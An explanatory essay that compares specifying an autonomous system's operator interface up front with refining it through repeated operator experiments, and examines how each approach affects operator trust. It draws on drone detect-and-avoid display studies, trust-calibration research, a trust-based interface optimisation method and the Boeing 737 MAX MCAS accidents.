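# Specifying or iteratively refining the operator interface of an autonomous system, and the effect on operator trust

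## Operators, interfaces and trust: what the choice is about

The operator interface of an autonomous system consists of the displays, alerts, controls and handover rules through which a person and the system inform and direct each other. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human commands. Examples include drones, automated cars, some spacecraft and software agents. The operator is the person who supervises the system, directs it or can override it. Designers can finalise the interface's specification before any operator tries it, or they can build a version, test it with operators and revise it as often as time and money allow. The choice affects how well operators do their work and, separately, how much they trust the system, which is harder to judge.

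In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) showed nine professional remote pilots videos of a drone flying east at 8,000 feet while another aircraft approached from the right. The two would collide if neither turned. The drone carried a detect-and-avoid system, which tracks nearby aircraft, works out how to keep a safe distance from them and sends its guidance to the pilot's screen on the ground. In one version, the system proposed a new route 160 seconds before the collision would have happened. The route appeared on the map as a blue line, a green block on the compass marked the heading to take, and an orange line showed how close the two aircraft would come. In service, the pilot would decide whether to fly the new route, often after talking to air traffic control.

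The designers of such a screen must first decide how much guidance it gives. *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations* (Shively and Fern, 2016), a briefing for the US aviation regulator, sorts drone displays on this basis. An informative display shows the traffic and leaves the pilot to choose the manoeuvre. A suggestive display marks a range of better or worse manoeuvres, as the other system in the video study did by showing in yellow the headings that the pilot should avoid. A directive display gives one specific manoeuvre, as the blue route does.

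The draft standard in the same briefing had three levels of alert, each with a spoken phrase and an expected response. The pilot responds to "Traffic, Monitor" by watching the other aircraft for a change of course. The pilot responds to "Traffic, Avoid" by agreeing a turn with air traffic control before making it. The pilot responds to "Traffic, Maneuver Now" by turning at once and telling the controller afterwards. The alerts therefore also determine who acts and in what order. The controls need the same care, since a pilot might enter a new heading by hand, try out a manoeuvre on screen before committing to it, or accept a ready-made one. Automated cars raise similar problems. Carsten (2018) argues that their interfaces have to make people understand what they should monitor and when they should step in.

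### Two meanings of "human-in-the-loop"

Writers on autonomous systems use the phrase "human-in-the-loop" for two different things. In the first sense, the person takes part in the system's decisions. *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) applies the term to machines that carry out a task for a while, then stop and wait for a human command. The Patriot missile system, for example, can select a target by rules that people have set, but it does not fire until the operator confirms. By contrast, a "human-on-the-loop" system such as the Phalanx naval gun finds and engages targets by itself while a supervisor watches and can press an abort button.

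In the second sense the person takes part in an experiment while the system is still under design. Shively and Fern describe a series of "human in the loop" simulations in which pilots flew simulated drones with different displays. Between simulations the team altered the displays in the light of the results, and carried some over as a fixed point for comparison. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, or AFRL, called its own 2017 comparison of drone displays an "operator-in-the-loop" assessment, which is a little clearer. Clearer still is "operator experiment": a test in which people operate the real or simulated system while researchers record their performance and judgements. (The video study is a borderline case, because its pilots could watch and judge but not steer.)

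The two senses are independent. A weapon that waits for human confirmation may have a console that no operator tried before delivery, and a fully automatic one may have an abort button whose size and position designers refined through ten experiments. The choice between specifying an interface and refining it concerns only the second sense.

### Specified, refined and continually adjusted interfaces

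A specified interface is one whose content and behaviour designers settle from analysis, models or standards before operators test it. Drone makers work partly in this way. Aerospace America reports that SC-228, an American standards committee, set out to codify the alerts and guidance that a remote pilot receives. A manufacturer who builds to such a standard starts with much of the interface already decided. A refined interface is one that designers have changed in response to one or more operator experiments. A round is one cycle of building a version, testing it with operators and deciding what to change.

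Most real interfaces fall between these two extremes. The committee's standard reaches the manufacturer as a specification, but evidence for it came from the simulations that Shively and Fern describe, in which the displays changed. Those simulations also began with a specification, since the team derived the basic display for the first simulation from reviews of the literature and of existing requirements. Designers choose how much to settle in advance, how many rounds of refinement to run, and how much each round may change.

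In a third approach, the interface has no final version and keeps changing during use, differently for each operator. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later research builds on, describes a simple related idea, adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine according to the state of both. In one flight simulation, the system handed engine monitoring back to the participants for ten minutes, and afterwards they caught substantially more of the automation's failures. Unlike refinement, which gives every operator the same improved interface, continual adjustment could give two pilots at neighbouring desks different alerts for the same drone.

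### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is needed only when both conditions hold, so a pilot would not need it if they had time to verify every proposed route, or if they had nothing to lose from a wrong one.

Reliance is the operator's behaviour towards the system, such as accepting its proposals, delegating to it, monitoring it or overriding it. Lee and See use a chain from social psychology to separate reliance from trust. Beliefs about the system feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit, which they often do not. A pilot may trust the blue route but have no time to set it up. An operator who is very confident in their own flying may steer by hand even though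 they think the system is perfectly good, and an overworked operator may rely on a system they doubt. Nahavandi instead describes trust as the operator's willingness to rely on the system, which makes it an intention. This common usage makes it harder to ask whether more trust leads to better reliance, because part of the answer is already in the definition.

Much of the early work on what trust depends on is Bonnie Muir's. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) credit Muir's 1987 paper with the idea that trust begins with an accurate mental model, which lets the operator understand and predict what the system will do. In 1994 Muir proposed a fuller model of trust in machines, drawing on theories of trust between people. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested that model on operators of a simulated industrial process and found that ratings of trust depended mainly on how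 competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even a fault with no effect on the overall result. This matters for interface design because a harmless fault can lower trust only if the operator can see it.

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do under current conditions. Muir's 1987 paper was about calibrating trust in this sense among users of decision aids. Lee and See plot the operator's trust against the system's capability. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (overtrust), and falls short of it below (undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust).

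An operator's trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong in particular situations. Suppose a drone's avoidance system works very well against aircraft that broadcast their position, and much less well against those it has to find by radar. A pilot with the same moderate trust in both cases will second-guess good advice in the first and accept poor advice in the second. Lee and See therefore add two further properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment or to the system as a whole.

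Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a more fundamental objection, that calibration presupposes that somebody can tell whether the system's output was correct and that the goals and options stay fixed while the operator decides. Where neither holds, they argue, asking whether to trust the machine distracts from better questions about what the decision is. This objection is strong for a software agent that gives open-ended advice, but much weaker for the drone, where the two aircraft either keep their distance or do not. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for such well-defined problems.

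### What goes wrong when trust and capability part

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two resulting failures misuse and disuse, terms the field still uses. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that could have helped. Overtrust tends to cause misuse and undertrust tends to cause disuse, though workload and other pressures can cause either without any change in trust.

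Lee and See give an example of each. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost part of the benefit of installing them. Disuse can reinforce itself, because an operator who has switched a controller off no longer sees it work and so has little reason to change their mind. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe a similar cycle in whole organisations in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. In this "trust gap", nobody trusts a spacecraft's autonomous control because it has had too little testing, and this distrust keeps it from being tested enough.

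False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is. In a hypothetical example, an alert sounds in 99% of real conflicts and 1% of harmless encounters, and one encounter in 1,000 is a real conflict. Over 100,000 encounters, the alert would sound for 99 of the 100 real conflicts and for 999 harmless encounters, so only about one alert in eleven would be genuine. A pilot who starts to ignore the alert is right that most are false, but will sooner or later ignore a real conflict.

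Operators also need situation awareness, which is distinct from trust. The usual account, from the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels, which are perceiving what is around, understanding what it means for the task, and projecting what will happen next. For the drone pilot, these are seeing the other aircraft, recognizing that the two courses cross, and knowing roughly where both will be in a minute. Trust can reduce situation awareness, because operators tend to monitor a highly trusted system less often. But a difference in trust does not always come with a difference in awareness. After each video, Stroeve and colleagues asked their pilots to pick the aircraft's true tracks out of six diagrams. The pilots got 28 of 36 right with the yellow bands and 29 of 36 with the blue route, although their trust in the route guidance was clearly higher. This is a narrow measure of awareness,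 because it tests memory of where the aircraft went and reveals little about projection.

### Why trust complicates the choice

The extra trust may not have come only from the better display, because the two displays belonged to different avoidance systems. In one encounter, the yellow bands led the simulated drone to turn left and right repeatedly until it was flying alongside the other aircraft without getting past it. The blue route took the drone around behind the other aircraft. In earlier computer simulations, the band system had failed to keep a safe distance in 25% of runs and the route system in none. Some of the pilots' extra trust was therefore probably deserved, and the study cannot separate that part from whatever trust drawing the route added. Separating them would require testing both displays with the same avoidance software.

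Other experiments suggest that an interface's appearance can strongly affect trust. Lee and See report that trust often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what the system can do. More realistic imagery in a target-detection aid raised trust and made people rely more on its cues. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Even cool colours and a balanced layout could increase trust in a website, although little is at stake on most websites and drone pilots may be less easily swayed. Appearance can also help calibrate trust. When experimenters used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was, participants gave more weight to the reliable ones.

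A display can therefore raise trust without changing the reliability of the system behind it. Suppose a team redraws the pilot's screen, leaves the avoidance software alone, and sees the average trust rating go up. The change has probably helped if the pilots had been rejecting sound routes, but it has made a collision more likely if they had been accepting routes without checking them. To tell which has happened, the team also needs to know how often the routes are right and what the pilots do with them. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust" for this reason.

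Designers who specify the whole interface in advance have to predict how much trust it will produce, and may find out only in service whether they were right. Those who refine it iteratively can observe operators' trust, but they also see operators' opinions, and it is easy to keep a change because people liked it. Preference doesn't reliably show even which display makes operators fastest. In a simulation reported in *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots* (Rorie and Fern, 2015), nine drone pilots manoeuvred fastest with directive guidance but preferred a tool for trying out manoeuvres of their own. If the display is adjusted continually, it may raise one pilot's trust in a drone while lowering another's, and the designers need a measure of the drone's capability good enough to tell which pilot was wrong.

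## The case for specifying the interface before operators use it

The blue avoidance route on a remote pilot's screen depends on the drone's radar, its computer and a radio link to the ground. If pilots in a late trial turn out to need another item, such as the uncertainty in the radar's estimate of the other aircraft's height, engineers have to change the radar software and the radio link's message format, then repeat tests that both had already passed. If somebody had asked at the start what pilots need to know, adding the item would have taken one more line in a requirements document.

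Much of the case for early specification rests on that difference in cost. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a guide for aviation designers who are new to human factors, urges them to consider as early as possible how person and machine will coordinate. It warns that once a design is final, it may be too late or too expensive to scrap.

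A written specification also gives safety assessors something to check against. ALPA's *Enabling New Airspace Features for a More Complex and Growing NAS* (2025), a paper from the airline pilots' union, describes design assurance as a structured process that runs alongside the design and confirms that each system matches its requirements. Assurance is stricter for systems whose failure could do more harm. With fixed requirements, an assessor can start from a hazard, find the alert that should reveal it, and then find the test in which that alert sounded. If a team redesigns the alert after every trial, it has to re-establish those links each time.

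Instructors benefit too, because they can write courses and procedures while engineers are still building the machine. Aircraft certification already links training to design. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training all depend on how severe assessors judge a failure to be. Early training could also help operators trust the machine. If trust begins with an accurate mental model, as Muir argued, then an operator whose course matched the finished machine has a sound basis for trust from the first day, whereas one who trained on the third version of a display and then meets the fifth has to unlearn part of the course.

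The best argument for specifying the interface first comes from rare failures. If a fault appears in one session out of 1,000, a series of 30 sessions has about a 3% chance of including it. Experimenters can stage the fault deliberately, but only if they have thought of it, and hazard analysis can help them do that. Leveson writes in *STPA Handbook* that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems, can identify early in development the "unknown unknowns" that engineers used to discover only in operation. This supports doing the analysis first, but experiments are still necessary, and experimenters can use the resulting list of faults to decide what to stage.

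Finally, each round of operator experiments needs simulators, staff and qualified operators. Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, suggest that formal design tools could reduce the number of costly testing rounds. They give no figures, and only experiments that compare specifying with prototyping can show whether the saving is real.

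### From a goal to a display requirement

Specification usually starts with task analysis. The analyst breaks a goal into tasks, and those into smaller tasks, until it is clear who or what should do each one and what information they need. The SafeTeam Consortium's guide uses a common form, hierarchical task analysis, in three phases. Designers first map the existing work, then divide it between person and machine, and finally look for risks in the proposed division.

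In the drone example, the goal is to keep a safe distance from other aircraft. To meet it, the pilot or the software must notice the other aircraft, judge whether it will come too close, choose a manoeuvre, agree it with air traffic control, fly it, and confirm that the danger has passed. In the system that draws a blue route, the software does the first three tasks and the pilot talks to the controller. The pilot therefore needs the new heading in a form they can read aloud, and needs to know how long they have to get an answer. From this the analyst can write a requirement that an engineer can build and a tester can check: from the moment the software proposes a route until the pilot accepts or rejects it, the screen shows the proposed heading in degrees and the seconds left to decide. If the pilot had to choose the manoeuvre, the screen would need to show something else, such as the range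 of safe headings, so the analyst has to establish who does each task before specifying the display.

Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, used task analysis on a harder problem. The US Department of Defense wanted one supervisor to manage several unmanned vehicles, a job that did not yet exist. Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on existing unmanned systems in sequence, with each group building on the previous group's work. Six experts reviewed a matrix of roles and tasks. Thirteen from a commercial drone provider then marked which tasks people and automation already did and how the two should share them in future. A further stage covered the information that the supervisor and the automation would have to exchange for some of the detection tasks.

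They did not ask the experts which displays they would like, because their earlier research had found that experts have poor intuitions about displays. This was sensible, since the drone pilots in Rorie and Fern's simulation preferred a tool that did not make them fastest, and treating their preferences as requirements would have misled a designer.

Cook and Smallman admit that the capabilities of future automation can only be estimated, but they argue that the core work will stay the same and that future supervisors will have the same limits of attention and memory as today's operators. This argument is convincing for attention and memory but much less convincing for trust, since experts cannot report how far they would trust a machine that nobody has built. Cook and Smallman describe user-centred design as a process that begins with requirements and continues through repeated prototypes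 and reviews, and they do not offer their analysis as a substitute for trials.

### Computing an interface from a model

Task analysis leaves a good deal to the analyst's judgement. Vinod and colleagues try to replace some of that judgement with a calculation. They begin with a linear model of the machine,

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x is the state, a list of the numbers that describe the machine at a given moment, and u is the list of control inputs. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B how the inputs change it. An interface is then a set S of readouts, which the designer picks from a fixed list of candidates. Vinod and colleagues call these candidates sensors, because each one reports a single quantity calculated from the state.

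Their small example is a robot that moves along a straight line and carries a camera that turns independently. Its state consists of four numbers: position, velocity, acceleration and camera heading. The inputs are the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the rate at which the camera turns. The operator's task is to keep the robot above a minimum speed. The display can show any combination of one or more of the four numbers, which gives 15 possible interfaces.

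To compare sets of readouts, Vinod and colleagues define the user information index, Γ(S), as the number of dimensions of the state that the operator can reconstruct from the readouts in a set S and their rates of change. A velocity readout has an index of two, because the operator sees velocity and can work out acceleration from how it changes. The next rate of change, jerk, doesn't count because it is a control input and not part of the state. A position readout has an index of three, because it gives position, velocity and acceleration. Adding the camera heading to position brings the index to four, which is the whole state. Adding velocity to position leaves it at three, because the operator could already work velocity out. In matrix terms, each readout contributes one row for itself and one for each usable rate of change, and Γ(S) is the rank of the matrix, meaning the number of linearly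 independent rows.

The index supplies a test for situation awareness. Let S_task be the readouts that define the task, here velocity alone. An interface passes if

Γ(S) = Γ(S ∪ S_task)

or in words, if adding the task's own readouts would tell the operator nothing new. The table applies the test to seven of the 15 interfaces.

| Readouts shown | Γ(S) | Γ with velocity added | Enough for the speed task? |
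|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 1 | 2 | No |
| Camera heading | 1 | 3 | No |
| Acceleration and camera heading | 2 | 3 | No |
| Velocity | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Position | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Velocity and camera heading | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Position and camera heading | 4 | 4 | Yes |

Acceleration fails because it shows only how the speed is changing, and the operator would also need to know the starting speed. Only three of the 15 interfaces fail, and all three are in the table.

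Trust enters as a minimum value for the index. Vinod and colleagues give each operator a number k, which runs from 1 for high trust up to the largest possible index (four for the robot) for the lowest trust, and they require Γ(S) ≥ k. Their reasoning is that the operator has to leave to the automation whatever they cannot reconstruct from the display, and that a distrustful operator will not want to leave much. The full problem is to find the smallest set of readouts that passes both tests:

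minimise |S| subject to Γ(S) = Γ(S ∪ S_task) and Γ(S) ≥ k

When k is 1 or 2, either velocity or position is enough on its own. When k is 3, only position is enough on its own. When k is 4, the operator needs both position and camera heading. Operators with less trust need more information, and the preference for small sets of readouts keeps unneeded ones off the screen.

The answer for k = 3 is odd, though, because an operator whose whole job is to keep the speed up would get a position readout and no speedometer. Showing both would also satisfy the constraints, but the calculation leaves out the speedometer as redundant. It is redundant only if an operator with situation awareness can reconstruct the rates of change of whatever is displayed, as Vinod and colleagues openly assume. People can do this roughly by watching a dot move along a line, but they are much worse at doing it from a changing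 number.

### The power grid

With four candidate readouts, a designer could find the answer by hand. The method is more useful for larger systems such as the IEEE 118-bus network, a standard test model of a power grid with 54 generators. (A bus is a junction where generators, lines or loads connect.) The system's 108-dimensional state consists of each generator's phase and the rate at which that phase changes, and the candidate readouts are the 54 phases. The operator has to maintain the flow of power to one substation, which requires knowing about the generators that connect to it directly.

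Vinod and colleagues computed interfaces for the normal grid and for three damaged ones, at three levels of trust. They defined high trust as a value of k ten below the index the task needs, moderate trust as ten above it, and no trust as the maximum of 108. The table gives the number of phase readouts in each solution.

| State of the grid | High trust | Moderate trust | No trust |
|---|---|---|---|
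| Normal | 17 | 22 | 54 |
| Bus 38 down | 7 | 12 | 54 |
| Line 65–66 down | 15 | 20 | 54 |
| Every other generator down | 15 | 17 | 28 |

In the first three rows, each reading gives only the state of its own generator, so an operator who trusts nothing must see all 54. With every other generator down, a reading also gives information about generators further away, and 28 readouts cover the whole state. (A smaller set may exist, because for this level of trust Vinod and colleagues used a fast approximate search that does not guarantee the minimum.) At high trust, the calculation drops two of the 17 generators that define the task, since the operator could deduce their phases from the other 15. Few designers would have found that by intuition. The search took about 27 hours on a laptop-class processor, whereas checking every combination would have taken far too long to be practical.

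A real operator might not be able to deduce the state from the readouts either. The 15 readouts must yield 52 dimensions of the state, an average of about three and a half each, so for at least one generator the operator must use the phase and its first three time derivatives. A computer could calculate and display these, but then they should count as readouts. Vinod and colleagues did not test the displays on grid operators. They show that the displays contain the information, which is necessary for situation awareness but not sufficient.

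### What the calculation leaves out

Vinod and colleagues say that they choose what the interface shows and leave aside how it shows it. That may be a natural limit for an engineer, but it is a problem when the concern is trust, because appearance alone can change trust, as Lee and See reported. Two displays with the same S could lead to quite different levels of trust, and the calculation would treat them as identical.

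The designer must know k before computing the interface, and Vinod and colleagues suggest taking it from a questionnaire such as the SHAPE Automation Trust Index, which asks for overall trust as a percentage. The deeper problem is that the operator's trust will change as they use the system, partly because of the interface itself. A distrustful grid operator who gets all 54 readouts may come to trust the automation after watching it do well for a month, and the display would then be too crowded by the method's own standard. Vinod and colleagues allow k to vary over time if sensors can track the operator's trust, but an interface that changes with k is no longer specified in advance.

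The model also doesn't measure whether the operator's trust is deserved, so high trust lowers the required amount of information even when the automation is poor. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, who trusted their navigation system while it took them off course, would have counted as high-trust users and qualified for the sparsest display. The situation-awareness test would guarantee them the readouts their task needs, but not a sign that the automation itself had gone wrong. The method therefore adapts the display to the operator's trust without calibrating that trust. Vinod and colleagues concentrate on the problems of low trust and say it may be possible to extend the method to overtrust.

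The last assumption is that the automation works. Vinod and colleagues require it to follow the operator's reference, which is the path or value the operator has asked for. In all their damaged grids, equipment is broken but the automation still works. They call the resulting interfaces "correct-by-design", which is true within the model. But if the automation acts on false data, which is when the operator most needs the display, the guarantee no longer holds.

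### The Boeing 737 MAX

The main objection to settling an interface by analysis comes from the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps in, and either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the steep reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later. MCAS had a narrow function, but it selected and carried out its action without a command.

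A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. In both crashes, the left angle-of-attack sensor was reading far too high, and MCAS, an automated flight-control function, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The NTSB examined Boeing's safety assessment, in which Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, re-trim the aircraft at once, and follow the memorised procedure for such failures. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. Based partly on them, Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

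Boeing had also tested pilots in an engineering simulator, where it moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement, whatever its cause, so it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The tests did not combine all these warnings with the stabilizer movement.

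Three crews had to respond to MCAS in flight. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew dealt with several movements before the captain cut the electric power to the trim. When the captain restored it, the problem returned, so the captain cut it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. Flight data suggest that the electric trim was back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS acted for the last time. The NTSB concluded that the crews responded in different ways and that none matched Boeing's assumptions.

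The objection applies beyond Boeing. Every interface specification includes a prediction, written or not, of what the operator will do. The drone alert "Traffic, Avoid" is safe only if pilots call the controller and then turn. A wrong prediction also affects the rest of the design. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, points out that assessors use assumptions about the crew's response to rate a failure's severity, and then use that rating to decide how much protection to build. According to Satcom Guru's blog post on the accidents, *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a rating of "hazardous" would have led Boeing to use a second, monitoring processor that the flight control computer already contained.

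### Was it only a bad specification?

Defenders of specification can reply that Boeing specified MCAS badly, and that a better hazard analysis would have caught the error before anyone flew. Rose's account gives this reply considerable support. Boeing had written down its assumption that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, but not its further assumption that a faulty MCAS would produce continuous movement. MCAS actually moved the stabilizer by a limited amount, pilots could counter it with their switches, and it then waited five seconds. The pilots' checklist described a runaway as movement that "occurs continuously". A careful reader comparing the checklist with a description of how MCAS behaved could have seen the mismatch without a simulator.

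Rose also explains why the standard assessment missed it. Assessors tend to list the assumptions they already doubt and have no systematic way to find the ones they have not thought of. They also look mainly for components that fail, but the MCAS software did what its designers had intended with the reading it received. Boeing also did not achieve the early integration that advocates of specification promise. An international panel of regulators found that MCAS was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents (Shepardson and Freed, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, 2019). The panel also found that Boeing had withheld key information about the aircraft from pilots (PBS, *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX*, 2019), and a specification can improve training only if the people who need it see it.

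Defenders of specifying the interface first often have STPA in mind as the better analysis. It treats both people and software as controllers. For each action a controller can take, the analyst identifies when the action would be unsafe, then asks why the controller might still treat it as appropriate. For MCAS, this question quickly leads to a false sensor reading, and for the pilots, to what they could see, hear and feel when they had to choose a checklist. In Rose's 2024 MIT thesis, an STPA of the systems involved in the accidents helped identify new assumptions and check assumptions about human responses.

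*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) provides broader evidence. About 20 experts from the FAA, along with others from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies, learned STPA and tried it on real aircraft systems. They found flaws that professional teams using standard methods had overlooked. Most of them also believed that STPA would have caught the problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. This opinion is weaker evidence than the flaws they found, because by then everybody knew what had gone wrong with the MAX, and some of the experts had missed part of the discussion of the accidents. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and nobody in the project took the method through a full certification.

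According to Satcom Guru, Boeing knew that a single faulty sensor could make MCAS act repeatedly, but discounted the danger because it assumed that the pilot would re-trim the aircraft after each movement, so that the second would be no worse than the first. If that is right, a longer list of scenarios would not have helped, because Boeing had already found the dangerous sequence and was wrong about how pilots would respond. An analyst can state such an assumption and show how much depends on it, but cannot work out from a model of the aircraft what a startled crew will do with a shaking control column and several alerts at once. The FAA and the industry had known about this gap for years. The NTSB cites a joint study from 2002 which found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

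The reply is partly right. The MAX is poor evidence against specifying interfaces in advance, because analysis on paper could have found much of the error, and the NTSB asked for better-tested assumptions, not for manufacturers to stop making them. It is strong evidence against leaving those assumptions untested, but it also gives reason to doubt that operator experiments are enough. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator and got reassuring results because the scenario left out most of what real crews would face. With better analysis, Boeing would have known what to include in the scenario, and better tests would then have shown how pilots responded.

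Later advice has gone in this direction. In an action plan published by the FAA (2022), a committee recommended that manufacturers carry out systematic human factors analyses of safety-critical functions and use operator feedback to validate their safety assessments. GAMA, the general aviation manufacturers' association, has since addressed whose responses to test in *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). The choice matters because a company pilot who knows the system well and expects a failure may respond quite differently from an airline pilot who has never heard of it.

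## The case for refining the interface through repeated operator experiments

Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond in an aircraft, even though pilots had flown earlier versions of it for decades. Predicting how operators will respond is even harder for an autonomous system that nobody has operated yet. Advocates of iterative refinement conclude that designers should give operators an early version, watch them work with it, change it and watch again.

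Repeated experiments help partly because operators cannot say in advance what they will need. *How to Design Usable Systems* (Gould, 1995), a guide for computer designers, points out that most users have no training in thinking through a design but can comment on a new idea if they see it in concrete form. If a designer asks a drone pilot what a future avoidance system should show, the pilot will probably describe a better version of today's traffic display. The same pilot, seeing the blue route for the first time, might want to know how old the radar data behind it are.

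A new system also changes the job it was meant to help with. In *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, Miller and Feigh (2019) ask how studies of present work can guide the design of technology that will transform that work, a question posed earlier by the safety researchers Woods and Dekker. The people planning the technology usually have only a vague picture of the future job, and they tend to be overconfident that the consequences they predict will be the only ones. Miller and Feigh's examples include air traffic controllers who rejected electronic flight strips and astronauts who made little use of electronic checklists. A pilot who used to choose manoeuvres and now approves the software's choices has to work out why the software chose a particular route, a task that no study of the old job would have revealed.

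Teams that refine an interface through repeated experiments still need analysis. Miller and Feigh criticise teams that build the technology first and repair it afterwards, a cycle that they say can continue until the money runs out. They would start from the constraints likely to remain in the future job, then build prototypes of both the tool and the job. Cook and Smallman had also started from such constraints in their task analysis.

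Finally, operators can misread an accurate display. Designers have trouble noticing this because they already know what every symbol means. Gould collected remarks from system designers, including "But that's not how I thought it worked". With autonomous systems, people are often wrong about who is in control. *The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025) describes how the operator of an uncrewed boat switches between autonomous cruising, manual override and docking, and may issue conflicting commands if the screen does not clearly separate these modes. Designers can specify a mode indicator, but they need a trial to find out whether operators notice it while docking.

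The layout alone can affect understanding. In *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, 16 participants flew simulated drones with an early version of a new collision-avoidance system. They reported understanding the system better, and feeling more comfortable with it, when its guidance appeared in an integrated display rather than a separate one, though people can feel that they understand a system when they do not. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence lowers trust, so a pilot who mistakes a deliberate turn for a fault will lose trust in software that is working correctly. If an experiment reveals this mistake, the designers can change the display to explain the turn.

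### Gould and Lewis's three principles

*Designing for usability* (Gould and Lewis, 1985) is the standard statement of the iterative approach. It proposes three principles for designing computer systems: an early and continual focus on users, empirical measurement of how people use the system, and iterative design, in which the team repeatedly modifies and tests the system. It contrasts this approach with trying to get the design right the first time and with relying on guidelines.

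Focusing on users means meeting them, because a written description leaves out what nobody thought to record. Gould describes how an IBM colleague, Dick Granda, watched customers install very large computers, a job that took about two weeks, and saw a lot of confusion that everybody had learned to tolerate. IBM then colour-coded the cables, packed each manual with the equipment it described, and reorganised the packaging. Installation time fell to a fifth of the original.

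Measurement means having intended users do real work with a simulation or prototype and recording how they perform and react. The team should set targets beforehand, such as a maximum error rate. For the drone, a target might be that pilots start a suitable turn within 20 seconds in nine out of ten encounters. A team that cares about calibrated trust also needs a target for how often pilots reject a bad route, because pilots could meet the first target by accepting every route.

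In *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles*, Cockton (2008) doubts that the principles explain the successes Gould and Lewis claimed for them. Their main example was a voicemail system developed at IBM, but the principles emerged during that project, so it cannot show what happens when a team follows them from the start. Cockton also argues that the examples reveal little about what makes iteration succeed. A test may show that users miss a target without showing why, and the team needs insight beyond the test results to find a remedy.

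In one of Cockton's examples, a user testing the voicemail system suggested a feature to remind people of messages that still needed action. Cockton thinks a basic understanding of human memory could have led the team to it earlier. He may be right, but the example can also support testing, because the psychologists leading the work had missed the feature. His criticism is a good reason to think harder before and between tests, but it does little to show that tests are unnecessary. Some controlled evidence from outside autonomous systems also supports iteration. *The Value of Iterative Design* (Bailey, 2005) reports a study in which users completed 16% more tasks over three or four versions.

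### One round, step by step

Each round begins with the choice of scenarios. To test whether pilots can judge the blue route well, for example, a team needs routine encounters in which the route is sound, and others in which the software proposes a poor route because a radar error gives the wrong height for the other aircraft. The scenarios should also include whatever else would be happening at the time, such as a busy controller or the kind of competing alarms that Boeing's tests left out. Failures should come at unpredictable moments, or pilots will learn when to be suspicious.

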